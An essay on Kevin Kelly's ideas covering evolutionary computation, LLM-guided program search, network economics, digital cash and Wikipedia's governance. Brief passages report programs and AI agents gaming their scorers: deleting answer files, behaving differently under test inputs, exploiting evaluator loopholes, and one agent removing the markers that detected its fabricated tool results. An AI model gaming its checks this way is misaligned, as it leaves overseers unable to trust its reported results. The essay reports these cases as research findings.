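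Choosing rewards well is difficult. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and many colleagues, collects researchers' stories of programs that exploited flaws in the goals they were given. In one project, simulated creatures were rewarded for moving fast, and some evolved into tall towers that fell over. In another, researchers scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave it and the other programs full marks.

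The collection also includes an example from Avida. Ofria wanted to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, so he measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment. Programs evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received the test inputs and copied quickly everywhere else. He then made the test inputs match those of the main environment.

Ray had tried to avoid fixed goals because he thought selection by a human standard could never be as creative as natural selection. In Tierra, success meant leaving more copies. But Ray quotes the theorist Peter Cariani, who warned that systems with their own standards "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes". Some researchers now argue that AI systems evolving in this way would come to favour themselves over people. A fixed goal makes the results more useful, but programs can evolve to score well on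 the chosen measure without doing what people want.

Ray's answer in *Out of Control* was to keep evolution away from users. He imagined breeders evolving software in back rooms and "neutering" it before release, so that it could no longer change. Kelly had pictured a word processor that evolved while its owner typed. So far, practice has mostly been closer to what Ray described.

### Language models as a source of mutations

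Random changes to code are usually harmful. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly used large language models, which have learned from human writing and code, to propose the changes instead. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is the best-known system of this kind.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate. The system gives a language model some earlier programs and prompts it for modifications. The system then runs and scores the new versions, and adds the best correct ones to its database while keeping the database varied. Then it repeats the process.

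Its most famous result is a way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, using fewer multiplications. Multiplying two 4×4 grids the usual way takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles 4×4 grids with 7 × 7 = 49. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a method that needs only 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The saving grows when a computer divides larger grids into blocks within blocks and applies the method at each level. A 1,024×1,024 grid has five levels, so the method needs about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's, since (48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90.

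AlphaEvolve started from a minimal code skeleton and evolved a search program, which then found the 48-step method. Google DeepMind says evolving the program took 15 mutations, some of which altered several parts of it at once. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports 14 improved matrix multiplication algorithms. Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

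These systems supply two of the ingredients on Kelly's list: directed changes, and changes to a whole group of functions at once. The changes are directed because the language model is given earlier programs and can draw on what people know about coding. So Kelly was right that random mutation and selection would need help, though he expected it to come from other features of natural evolution. It came mainly from a model trained on human work.

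People still decide what counts as success, but their effort has shifted from writing the solution to describing it precisely enough for a machine to score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that the user typically provides AlphaEvolve's evaluator, and that AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes, for instance when an evaluator checked a condition only at sample points. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

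Evolutionary searches also still get stuck. *SeaEvo* (2026) describes searches that kept making small refinements to one kind of program after these had stopped improving the results. It proposes storing each program's strategy in ordinary language, grouping similar strategies, and steering the search towards neglected ones. Hillis's parasites had a similar effect by making common solutions less successful.

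### Can evolution change its own methods?

Kelly's ninth law calls for this, but in 2026 he still said nobody knew how to program it. Several recent systems have at least begun to do it.

The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely feasible, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are AI models equipped with tools and instructions for writing software. In each round it selects some agents, has them modify their own code, and tests the results. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Newer models score far higher without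 this process, so the improvement matters more than the final scores.

The agents changed the code around the language model but not the model itself, and they couldn't change how the system maintained the archive or chose parents. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for no longer making up the results of tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' software used to detect made-up results. Such loopholes are still a problem when programs rewrite themselves.

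Later systems change more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. *EvoX* (2026) evolves the search strategy itself. When progress stalls, a language model writes a new strategy based on how earlier ones performed. This approach consistently improved on previous methods across nearly 200 problems. *Hyperagents* (2026) builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine but combines the agent and the procedure for improving it into one program that can rewrite both.

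Both papers appeared before Kelly updated his essay in May 2026. Taken literally, his statement was already out of date, because researchers could make an evolutionary system change some of its own methods. His broader point still holds. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls systems such as *Hyperagents* "fully open-ended", but also says that research on open-endedness aims to reproduce the unbounded novelty of biological evolution. Better scores on tasks that people chose don't meet that standard. Researchers would have to show that, long after they stop adding tasks, a system keeps producing new kinds of ability, which Tierra failed to do.

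Kelly's forecast that artificial evolution will become society's central organising force still has well over a century and a half to run. So far, the strongest force in software has been the training of neural networks, which mostly does not work by evolution. Training calculates which way to adjust each of a network's numbers to reduce its errors, whereas evolution tries variations and keeps the better ones. AlphaEvolve's mutations come from networks trained this way, and the search program that produced its matrix multiplication record used the same kind of calculated adjustment.

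## The network economy

Kelly expected companies, like software, to work better with less design from the top. In chapters 11 and 12 of *Out of Control*, he predicts what networks will do to firms, markets and money. He planned another chapter that would have treated the whole economy as "almost like an organism", but left it out because, he recalled in 2026, the book was already too big.

### Firms that are mostly network

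One of Kelly's main examples in *Out of Control* is the jeans maker Levi Strauss. When a shop in Buffalo sells a pair of stone-washed jeans, its cash register reports the sale that night. Levi's network adds the sale to those from 3,500 other stores and within hours orders more jeans from Belgium or more dye from Germany. Kelly also describes how Federal Express stored and delivered computer parts for IBM, so that an IBM employee might never touch a part IBM had sold, and asks, "Who is in charge?"

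Kelly tends to treat distributed work and distributed control as the same thing. At Levi Strauss, the work happens in many places, but the sales data flow into the company's own system, and the company decides what that system orders. The coordination is about as central as it was in Carpenter's auditorium.

In *Out of Control*, Kelly then imagines Upstart Car, a company that is "pure network". A dozen people share an office in Palo Alto, and crews in a former warehouse assemble cars from Singaporean engines and parts from Mexico, Utah and Detroit. Other companies repair the robots and answer the phones. Upstart pays only about 100 workers directly. Kelly thinks owning the whole chain of production is a liability when the economy shifts daily.

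Kelly concedes that, according to research, it costs more to maintain the quality of a job spread across several companies, but he expects networks to lower this cost. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because dealing through the market is costly, but he added that the telephone and telegraph would tend to make firms larger, since managers could use them to run distant operations. Networks make it cheaper both to hire outsiders and to manage employees, so they could make firms smaller or larger.

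Both have since happened. Apple, which Kelly cites as a pioneer of outsourcing, still has other companies assemble its products, but it employs more than 150,000 people and designs its own processors. BYD, the Chinese company that sold the most battery-electric cars in 2025, is nearly the opposite of Upstart Car. It makes its own batteries and many of its own chips, and employs several hundred thousand people.

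### Cash that leaves no trail

Kelly thought a network economy needed electronic cash. He explains in *Out of Control* that ordinary payment cards were unsuitable because every shop would keep a record of its customers' purchases, and companies would combine the records into detailed marketing profiles. He preferred a scheme by David Chaum, an American cryptographer in Amsterdam, that lets a bank sign a digital coin without seeing its serial number.

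In the toy version below, every result is the remainder after dividing by 33. The bank signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, an exponent it keeps secret. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it.

1. Alice's card picks a serial number, 19, and a secret number, 2.
2. The card disguises the serial number by multiplying it by the cube of the secret number. Since 19 × 8 = 152, the remainder is 20, and the card sends this to the bank.
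3. The bank takes a dollar from Alice's account and signs the 20. The remainder of 20⁷ is 26.
4. The card divides 26 by its secret number to get 13, which is the bank's signature on 19.
5. Alice pays a shop with the numbers 19 and 13. The shop cubes 13 to get 2,197, which leaves a remainder of 19, so the coin is genuine.
6. The shop sends both numbers to the bank, which checks that nobody has already spent coin 19.

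The bank saw 20 and 26 when Alice withdrew the coin, and 19 and 13 when the shop deposited it. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the bank cannot match the withdrawal to the deposit, because for any withdrawal and any payment there is some secret number that would link them. Kelly adds that the shop can wait until the end of the day to contact the bank. If Alice spends a coin twice, the extra information from the second payment reveals her identity.

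Kelly expected such money to spread through an effect he calls the "Fax Effect". A single fax machine is worthless, but each new one makes the others more useful. Once enough people had digital cash, he thought, its growth would be unstoppable. Digital cash never reached that point. Chaum's company, DigiCash, went bankrupt in September 1998, according to a January 1999 magazine article reposted by The Monetary Future (2009).

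Chaum guessed correctly that public transport would be one of the easiest places to start. Hong Kong's Octopus card began as a fare card in 1997 and spread to shops, but a single company runs it. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, doesn't need a bank, but it records every payment in a public ledger. It is also concentrated, since two groups of "miners", who add payments to the ledger, have at times produced more than half of its new entries. Most everyday electronic payments still go through cards and apps that leave the records Kelly worried about.

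In *Out of Control*, Kelly makes the broader claim that "encryption always wins". Users can lengthen their keys to stay ahead of code-breakers, and free programs such as PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) become more useful as they spread. Encryption now protects most web traffic, but it usually keeps out eavesdroppers, not the company at the other end. A shopper's encrypted connection to Amazon does not stop Amazon from recording the purchase.

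Tim May, a leading member of the "cypherpunks" who promoted these tools, argued in *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities* that the tools were eroding government power. Kelly similarly thought a centralised government could no longer guarantee privacy in a distributed network. He expected people to hire firms such as an imaginary "Little Brother, Inc." to sell their personal details for them at the best price. Instead, large advertising companies collect the details themselves, usually in exchange for free services.

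Another scheme in *Out of Control* suggests how revenue might be divided. Peter Sprague, the chairman of the chipmaker National Semiconductor, had built a meter that let people copy encrypted information freely but charged them to decrypt it. He imagined a writer who sells an obscene limerick a day to 10,000 people at 10 cents each. Of the $365,000 this would bring in each year, Sprague would pay the writer $120,000. The business that runs the meter would keep the other two thirds or so, a split Kelly does not comment on.

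### From the hive to business advice

In *New Rules for the New Economy*, Kelly (1997) turns these ideas into twelve rules for readers of *Wired*. "A trillion dumb chips connected into a hive mind is the hardware," he writes, and the network economy is the software that runs on it. He advises companies to connect everything, give products away to build a network, and let outsiders contribute. A carmaker, for example, should set standards, share its knowledge, and encourage its suppliers to invent the car.

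Kelly is less cautious here than he was in 1994. He thought then that air traffic control was no place for surprises, but now he proposes making flying safer by letting aircraft communicate with one another and choose their own paths. The 1998 book version is more cautious. In *Embrace the Swarm* he rejects "complete surrender to the bottom", and uses the story of Carpenter's stalled submarine to show why.

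The book's central idea is that a network's value grows faster than its membership. In *New Rules for the New Economy*, Kelly compares a dairy with a telephone network. A dairy with ten customers that gains an eleventh sells 10 per cent more milk. But if ten telephone customers all call one another, they make about 10² = 100 calls a day, and eleven make about 11² = 121. This is Metcalfe's law, named after the engineer Bob Metcalfe, who said that the value of a network with *n* members is proportional to *n*².

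In the 1997 essay, Kelly says mathematicians have proved that a network's value grows as the square of its membership, *n*. They can prove that the number of possible pairs grows roughly as *n*², but not that every pair is worth the same, and most people never call most other people. In 2005 the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Benjamin Tilly proposed *n* log *n* as a better estimate, which grows only a little faster than membership. The choice of formula matters a great deal to the question of who ends up with the customers. Kelly had written that "the precise arithmetic is not important", though he thought *n*² was too low because people online can also form groups.

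### How early luck can decide a market

Kelly took the term "increasing returns" from Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute. Older economics mostly assumed diminishing returns. Under that assumption, Arthur explains in *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (Harvard Business Review), a company that gets ahead eventually runs into limits, and prices and market shares settle at a predictable level. With increasing returns, getting ahead makes it easier to get further ahead.

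In the 1980s, Arthur and the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski studied this process with imaginary urns. In the simplest version, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. Each added ball represents a customer whose chance of choosing either of two products is proportional to the number of people who already have it.

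The chance of drawing red twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues are equally likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Any particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. When the urn holds 100 balls, it is therefore as likely to contain 1 red ball as 50 or 99.

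The shares settle down in any one run, but no one can predict where. The first few draws matter most. If the first ball drawn is red, red's share jumps from 50 to 67 per cent. Once there are 500 balls of each colour, drawing another red raises red's share only to 50.05 per cent. After three reds at the start, red has a 15 in 16 chance of having the larger share in the long run, even though the balls differ only in colour.

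Even so, this urn seldom produces a near-monopoly. One colour ends up with more than 90 per cent of the balls in only a fifth of runs. The result changes if the pull towards the leader is stronger or weaker. The table compares three cases, in which each colour's chance depends on its number of balls, the square root of that number, or its square.

| Chance depends on | Next ball is red, with 60 red and 40 blue | Next ball is red, with 90 red and 10 blue | In the long run |
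|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the number | 55% | 75% | The shares even out |
| Number | 60% | 90% | Early luck sets the shares |
| Square of the number | 69% | 99% | One colour takes every draw |

With squares, the chance that red wins the first draw is 1/2, and if it keeps winning, its later chances are 4/5, 9/10, 16/17 and so on. Over infinitely many draws, these chances multiply to about 0.27. Blue has the same chance, so in 54 per cent of runs every draw gives the same colour. In the other runs the lead may change, but eventually one colour gets so far ahead that the other never comes up again.

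Kelly's formula gives exactly this urn if people choose networks in proportion to their value, because he puts a network's value at *n*². If the value is *n* log *n* instead, the leader's share still rises towards 100 per cent, but far more slowly. If one network has 600,000 members and its rival 400,000, the leader attracts 69 per cent of newcomers under Kelly's rule and about 61 per cent under *n* log *n*. A better product, a lower price or a new invention could overcome the smaller lead.

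The urn shows how an inferior product could win, but it isn't evidence that one ever did. Arthur's well-known example was VHS video recorders beating Betamax. Kelly sensibly replies that VHS could record for longer, and that apparently inferior winners often turn out to be slightly better in some important way. He also points out that the Dvorak keyboard, supposedly an improvement on QWERTY, wasn't any faster.

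### Two laws that conflict

Kelly's nine laws include "Distribute being" and "Cultivate increasing returns". In an urn model with strong positive feedback, increasing returns destroy the distribution that the first law is supposed to create. Both ideas already appeared in the 1994 summary of network economics, where Kelly promised "increased decentralization of all functions" and also "Them that has, gets", but he did not discuss how they fit together.

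In *New Rules for the New Economy* (1998), Kelly acknowledges that the network economy is winner-take-all at worst and winner-take-most at best. He considers single sellers desirable because one large network is worth more than several small ones. His formula squares the number of members, so 3,000 people in one network are worth 9 million units, while three separate networks of 1,000 are worth only 3 million in total. But he finds it intolerable to depend on a single source of innovation, which he calls "monovation". His remedies are open systems, public-domain ideas and free source code.

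Google shows how far the concentration can go. In August 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta found that it had handled almost 90 per cent of general searches in the United States in 2020, up from 80 per cent in 2009. On mobile devices, its share was almost 95 per cent. Google used the data from these searches to improve its results, a clear case of increasing returns. But it also paid other companies $26.3 billion in 2021, mainly to make it the default search engine on phones and browsers, so its lead did not depend on network dynamics alone. In April 2025 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for the technology that places advertisements on websites.

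Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reported in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud computing, the renting of computing power over the internet. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider in a year. This concentration is a weaker example of Kelly's law, since one customer gains little directly when another joins. The expense of building data centres and the difficulty of switching probably explain more of the two companies' share.

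Kelly also thought a network's success could reverse as quickly as it came, and predicted that if Microsoft faltered, its profits would fall as steeply as they had risen. Microsoft largely missed the shift to smartphones, yet it made a net profit of about $102 billion in the year to June 2025, with much of its growth coming from the cloud. Arthur had foreseen this better when he said, in a remark quoted in *New Rules for the New Economy*, that dominance may consist of "successively taking over more and more threads of the web of technology".

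Some networks have nevertheless stayed decentralised while growing very large. More than 70,000 separately run networks exchange traffic to make up the internet, and none of them owns it. Anyone can set up a website or an email server without permission. Increasing returns work here as well, but they strengthen a shared standard, such as email, that no company owns. A customer of the smallest email provider can write to a customer of the largest, so joining the largest brings no extra people to write to.

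However, Kelly's remedies can keep a standard open without preventing a company from dominating what people build on top of it. Google built its search engine on the open web, and Amazon's cloud depends heavily on Linux, a free operating system that anyone can copy.

### Does the hive hide power?

Kelly's critics thought he made this kind of power hard to see. Best and Kellner, in *Kevin Kelly's Complexity Theory*, describe his imagined future as one of open, decentralised systems with widely dispersed control. They object that borrowing the logic of biology makes a particular form of capitalism look like a natural development and distracts readers from the corporations that profit from it. Kirkus Reviews' review of *New Rules for the New Economy* complained that Kelly gleefully welcomed a culture in which economic values guide decisions in every part of life.

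Fred Turner was more interested in why such ideas were attractive. In *How Digital Technology Found Utopian Ideology*, he describes a "utopian near-consensus" in the mid-1990s, when pundits and chief executives expected the internet to level social hierarchies. His 2006 book treats Kelly's hive as a metaphor for the New Economy that flattered the people who were prospering from it. In an online discussion, *From Counter Culture to Cyber Culture* (2007), Turner says that networks are as central to power as they were fifty years earlier, but now have the legitimacy of "bohemian cool". Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron had made a related criticism in their 1995 essay *The Californian Ideology*, arguing that people in Silicon Valley combined hippie ideas of freedom with faith in the market and forgot how much public money had funded their technology.

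The comparison with bees is also flawed because buyers, workers and shareholders have different interests. The magazine Variant quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis: "The hive or herd are not societies". Scouts in a swarm may disagree about which tree is best, but they will all live in the one they choose. In an economy, an outcome that suits the network as a whole can still be bad for many of its members. The economist Paul Krugman, quoted in the Bactra Review piece, accuses popular writers on complexity of forgetting that self-organisation is not necessarily good.

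Kelly put the case for networks most forcefully in *The Electronic Hive* (1994), which Harper's Magazine published opposite a sceptical essay by the critic Sven Birkerts. He argued that nobody had been more wrong about computers than George Orwell, because they were bringing about the end of authority. He said computers "elevate the power of the small player" and made every member of the network a producer as well as a consumer. At the time, the internet had no dominant company, and its users proudly called it the largest functioning anarchy in the world.

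Kelly was right that small players would gain. Someone with no publisher or broadcaster can now reach millions of people. But they usually do so through a search engine or platform whose owner decides what to display, and governments have used the same networks for mass surveillance. In *The Local-Global Flip*, Lanier (2011) warns that those who get close to the centre of a computer network can redesign the world to their own advantage, a temptation that the hive image leaves out.

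The charge that Kelly hides power is fair to the Harper's essay but less so to his work as a whole. He foresaw the marketing profiles in 1994, and wrote in 1998 that those who own or control a standard are "disproportionately rewarded". He was wrong to treat this as unavoidable. He says the network economy can't have the benefits of a common standard without an owner who profits from it, yet TCP/IP, the standard the internet runs on, has no such owner. Its developers worked with American government money and published it for anyone to use. Best and Kellner are therefore right on the main point, which is that control of a network depends partly on law, money and deliberate choices that can't be understood by studying beehives.

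In September 2025, Mehta declined to break up Google but ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. Google appealed. The order would force on Google something close to the openness Kelly had recommended in 1998.

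## Wikipedia and the dispute over collective wisdom

Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit, started in January 2001 and soon became the standard example of a human hive mind. Kelly had expected it to fail, and its success changed his mind about how much amateurs could do without an editor. It is also unusually well documented, because the site keeps nearly every version of every article, along with the name or internet address of whoever changed it.

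### Lanier's objection to crowds as authors

In *Digital Maoism* (2006), an essay for the online magazine Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained that Wikipedia kept calling him a film director. He had made one experimental short and hoped nobody would see it again. Whenever he corrected the entry, someone changed it back within a day. Reporters had twice asked him about his film career.

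Lanier was less worried about Wikipedia itself than about the growing belief that a collective is wiser than its members. He thought readers learn a great deal from knowing who wrote something and why, whereas Wikipedia blends its sources into one anonymous voice that sounds authoritative. He thought websites that ranked news automatically were worse, because nobody took responsibility for the result. "The hive mind is for the most part stupid and boring," he wrote. On 27 May 2006 he looked at popurls, a site that combined several such rankings and that Kelly had recommended for watching the hive mind. It gave a record for eating ice cream at least as much prominence as an earthquake in Java that killed more than 5,000 people.

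He also thought collectives appealed to organisations whose staff were afraid of being wrong. His consulting clients used to ask for his opinion, but now they often had him fill in surveys or adjust a group essay. In his experience, the results lost subtlety and tended to confirm what the organisation already believed.

Lanier accepts that crowds are sometimes better than individuals. When students guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, for example, the average is usually very close. He thinks a collective is likely to do well if someone else sets the question, the answer can be judged by a simple result, such as a number, and individuals do much of the quality control. If any condition is missing, he says, the collective becomes "unreliable or worse".

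Wikipedia meets at most one of Lanier's conditions, the one about quality control. Its volunteers choose their own topics, and no single number measures the quality of an article. By his rule, it should therefore be unreliable.

### Kelly's reply

Edge published replies that June. In *Responses to Jaron Lanier's essay* (2006), Kelly agrees with much of the criticism. He says that no online hive mind is pure, and that Wikipedia has an elite at its centre and far more deliberate design than most people realise. He also says that evolution without design is too slow for people in a hurry, because it works only by killing what fails. But he thinks ignoring the hive would be even more stupid than listening only to it, since the hive produces raw material that designers can improve.

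Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University and wrote about online groups, thought "hive mind" was a catchphrase used by people who didn't know how Wikipedia worked. He pointed out that a small group of participants wrote and enforced its editorial policies. Larry Sanger, who had founded the site with Jimmy Wales, shared some of Lanier's concerns. When Sanger criticised Wikipedia in 2004 for failing to respect expertise, many people replied that its success had made experts unnecessary. Sanger valued Wikipedia as a way to organise an enormous amount of work, but saw no special wisdom in averaging people's views.

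Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, researchers at IBM, looked up what had happened to Lanier's corrections. Someone without an account had typed increasingly frustrated complaints into the article itself, including "This is Jaron — really," and another editor had apparently taken this for vandalism. Wikipedia's guidelines already warned that a person who seems to be vandalising a biography may be its subject. By the time the researchers looked, editors on the article's discussion page were agreeing to remove the claim about film-making. These editors were hardly the mindless mob of Lanier's essay, but his complaint has some force, because he needed to know Wikipedia's procedure as well as the facts.

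### How Kelly changed his mind

In *What Have You Changed Your Mind About*, Kelly (2008) gave Wikipedia as his answer to Edge's annual question. He had assumed that bored pranksters would ruin an open encyclopedia and that even honest contributors would misremember things. Every leaderless group writing project he had joined had produced "forgettable trash". His skepticism is surprising because he had told readers of *Out of Control* to build from the bottom up.

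Kelly attributes Wikipedia's success mainly to its revert function, which lets anyone restore an earlier version of an article. Repairing a page therefore takes less effort than damaging it. He also says the site has a minimum of rules and elites, and a bureaucracy so small that it is almost invisible.

Within weeks he was stressing the opposite in *The Bottom is Not Enough*, posted on his blog in February 2008. The post repeats much of his 2006 reply, including the point about the elite at the centre. He recalls arguing in the early days of the web that amateurs' work would always need editors to select and shape it. He was shocked when Wikipedia did so well without them, but on a closer look he decided that it did have some guidance from above and had succeeded so quickly because of it. "Editorship and expertise are like vitamins," he writes, because a large body needs only a trace of them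 and too much is toxic. He had drawn much the same lesson from Carpenter's stalled submarine.

His example is Wales, who banned persistent vandals on the advice of trusted editors. This saved years of work on rules for dealing with them automatically.

Kelly says that a crowd needs help from above because it is too slow on its own, but he makes two different claims about time. He writes that dumb things can become smarter than we think if they have long enough, and also that the hive mind will "never" take us to our goal. If time were the only problem, the hive would get there eventually. But natural selection doesn't aim at accurate articles, however long it runs. Somebody has to decide that an encyclopedia should be neutral, or that a good joke doesn't belong in it, so Lanier's question of who sets the task gets closer to the problem.

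Lanier also saw that some crowds move too fast. The text of Wikipedia's most disputed articles kept changing back and forth, and the site had recently limited how often one person could remove other people's words. This control from above helped by slowing the crowd down.

### The comparison with Britannica

In December 2005, Nature published the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy. Its news staff chose 50 scientific topics and, for each, sent an expert the entries from Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica's website without saying which was which. The 42 usable reviews listed 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per entry compared with three. The reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. Wikipedia's entry on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev had 19 errors and Britannica's had 8, so this one topic accounts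 for 11 of the 39 errors separating the totals.

Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) called for a full retraction of Nature's study. The company argued that a third more errors in Wikipedia was a large difference, and that dozens of Britannica's own supposed errors were matters of opinion or reviewers' mistakes. Nature had also given reviewers parts of articles and then counted omissions. One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids. For another topic, Nature had joined passages from two Britannica articles.

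Nature (2006) refused to retract. It replied that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias, and that reviewers who didn't know the source would be equally likely to make mistakes about either. It added that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

Hiding each article's source from reviewers protects against their bias, but they would still have found more omissions in Britannica's articles if Nature shortened those more heavily. If Britannica's objections were all correct and covered nearly half of its 123 errors, about 62 would remain, and Wikipedia would have 2.6 times as many. This is close to the worst case for Wikipedia, since nobody checked the reviewers' list of Wikipedia errors for mistakes.

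Even so, an encyclopedia written by unpaid strangers with two and a half times as many errors as Britannica would be far better than the junk Kelly had expected. This also counts against Lanier's rule, at least for science. Lanier argued that scientific topics suit Wikipedia because they cause little controversy and attract competent graduate students. The comparison did not test articles on politics. Several reviewers also found the Wikipedia entries confusing and badly organised, which fits Lanier's view that crowds write without a coherent voice.

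### How Wikipedia settles disagreements

Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and relies on other people to check them afterwards. A disagreement typically goes like this:

1. An editor changes an article.
2. Someone who dislikes the change reverts it.
3. The first editor explains the change on the article's discussion page, and the two look for wording they can both accept.
4. If they fail, they invite other editors to comment. When the discussion ends, someone who took no part in it may judge which side has the better arguments under Wikipedia's policies. The larger side does not automatically win.
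5. If people keep reverting each other, an administrator can lock the page or block them. In the English edition, anyone who makes more than three reverts on a page within 24 hours risks a block.
6. The Arbitration Committee, which editors elect, handles the worst conflicts. It can ban people, but it does not decide what an article should say.

Administrators are volunteers too. Other editors choose them after examining their record. The English edition has roughly 800 administrators for more than seven million articles. They can delete pages and block users, but their opinions about content have no extra weight. Programs called bots automatically remove the most obvious vandalism. In 2012 the busiest, ClueBot NG, reverted more than 40,000 edits a month, typically within five seconds. A charity, the Wikimedia Foundation, runs the servers and employs the programmers and lawyers, but leaves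 the writing to volunteers.

### Who writes the articles

Wales once said that 2 per cent of users did 75 per cent of the work. The programmer Aaron Swartz disagreed. He looked at how much text people had added to a few articles and concluded that occasional contributors had written most of it, while the regulars mainly tidied up. Both could be right, because fixing a comma and writing a whole page each count as one edit.

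Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, measured editors' contributions by how often people viewed the words they wrote. Each word an editor added to an article counted once for every view of the article, until another editor removed the word. The study covered 58 million edits made up to October 2006, left out very common words, and estimated past views from server logs and other traffic data. The most active 0.1 per cent of editors, about 4,200 accounts, had written 44 per cent of the words people saw, and their share was growing.

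Anonymous editors, whom the researchers left out of some calculations, had written about a quarter of the words that readers viewed. They had also done the damage in about three quarters of the views of damaged pages. Wikipedia could have prevented most of the damage by locking them out, but it would have lost a lot of useful writing.

Kelly treats the elite at Wikipedia's centre as evidence of control from above, but a small group can do most of the work without being in charge. In a swarm of thousands of bees, a few hundred scouts choose the nest without controlling the others from above. Wikipedia's core has power over other contributors only where it can exclude or overrule them.

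Wikipedia also corrects damage less reliably than it appears to. Priedhorsky and colleagues found 2.1 million incidents of damage, and editors repaired 42 per cent of them before anyone was likely to have seen them. Yet people viewed damaged pages 188 million times, or about 90 times per incident. Most of the harm therefore came from a minority of slow repairs. In early 2006 someone deleted the entire text of the article "Message", and it stayed blank for 35 hours, during which people viewed it about 120,000 times. The page was popular, but people edited it only about once every 19 days.

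By October 2006, about one in 150 page views was of a damaged page. The proportion had grown exponentially until that June, when bots that repair vandalism came into wide use, and then dropped. The method could detect only damage that somebody later reverted, so it missed falsehoods nobody had noticed.

### Why editors left after 2007

The number of people making at least five edits a month to the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues investigated whether newcomers had got worse or the site had become less welcoming. They sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, and volunteers judged each person's first edits without knowing when they were made.

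From 2006 onwards, the share of newcomers who were at least trying to help held steady at about 80 per cent. But between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of these well-meaning newcomers who had a first edit reverted rose from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent. The share who were still editing two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent.

Halfaker and colleagues put much of the blame on the tools that editors had built to cope with Wikipedia's popularity. One of these, Huggle, shows users suspicious edits one after another and lets them reject each with a single click. When newcomers tried to discuss a revert, editors who had made it by hand replied 56 per cent of the time in 2010. Huggle users replied to only 7 per cent of such attempts on average. The rules had also become harder to change. Editors adopted 27 of 217 proposed policies and guidelines in 2005, and 24 of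 348 the next year.

Reverts probably discouraged newcomers, but they can't directly explain most of the fall in retention. About 12 more newcomers in every 100 had a first edit reverted in 2007 than a year earlier. If a quarter of those 12 would otherwise have stayed, losing them would lower retention by three percentage points, but it fell by 14. Deleted articles, automatic warnings and later reverts may account for some of the rest. The researchers also found that retention declined over the years even after allowing for rejection.

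The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, describes similar declines in seven other large language editions while readership kept growing. Each edition makes many of its own rules, so the English edition's policies can't be the whole explanation.

### Fewer readers and more AI text

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia stopped falling around 2014 and has been roughly 40,000 a month in recent years. Readership is the newer worry. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that people were viewing about 8 per cent fewer pages than a year earlier, excluding traffic from bots that imitate people. It blamed search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text, and the popularity of video among young people.

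Fewer visitors mean fewer potential editors and donors. Wikipedia is now in the position of the reporters Lanier described in 2006, when he complained that Google News was richer than the reporters whose work it displayed. He also complained that Wikipedia had absorbed texts from other websites.

Kelly credited Wikipedia's success to repairing a page being easier than damaging it. AI can reverse that advantage, because someone with a chatbot can produce a plausible article with invented references in seconds, and an editor may need an hour to check it. In 2024 Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff ran two AI detectors on nearly 3,000 English articles created that August. They had set the detectors to flag only 1 per cent of articles written before chatbots became common. One of them flagged about 5 per cent of the new articles.

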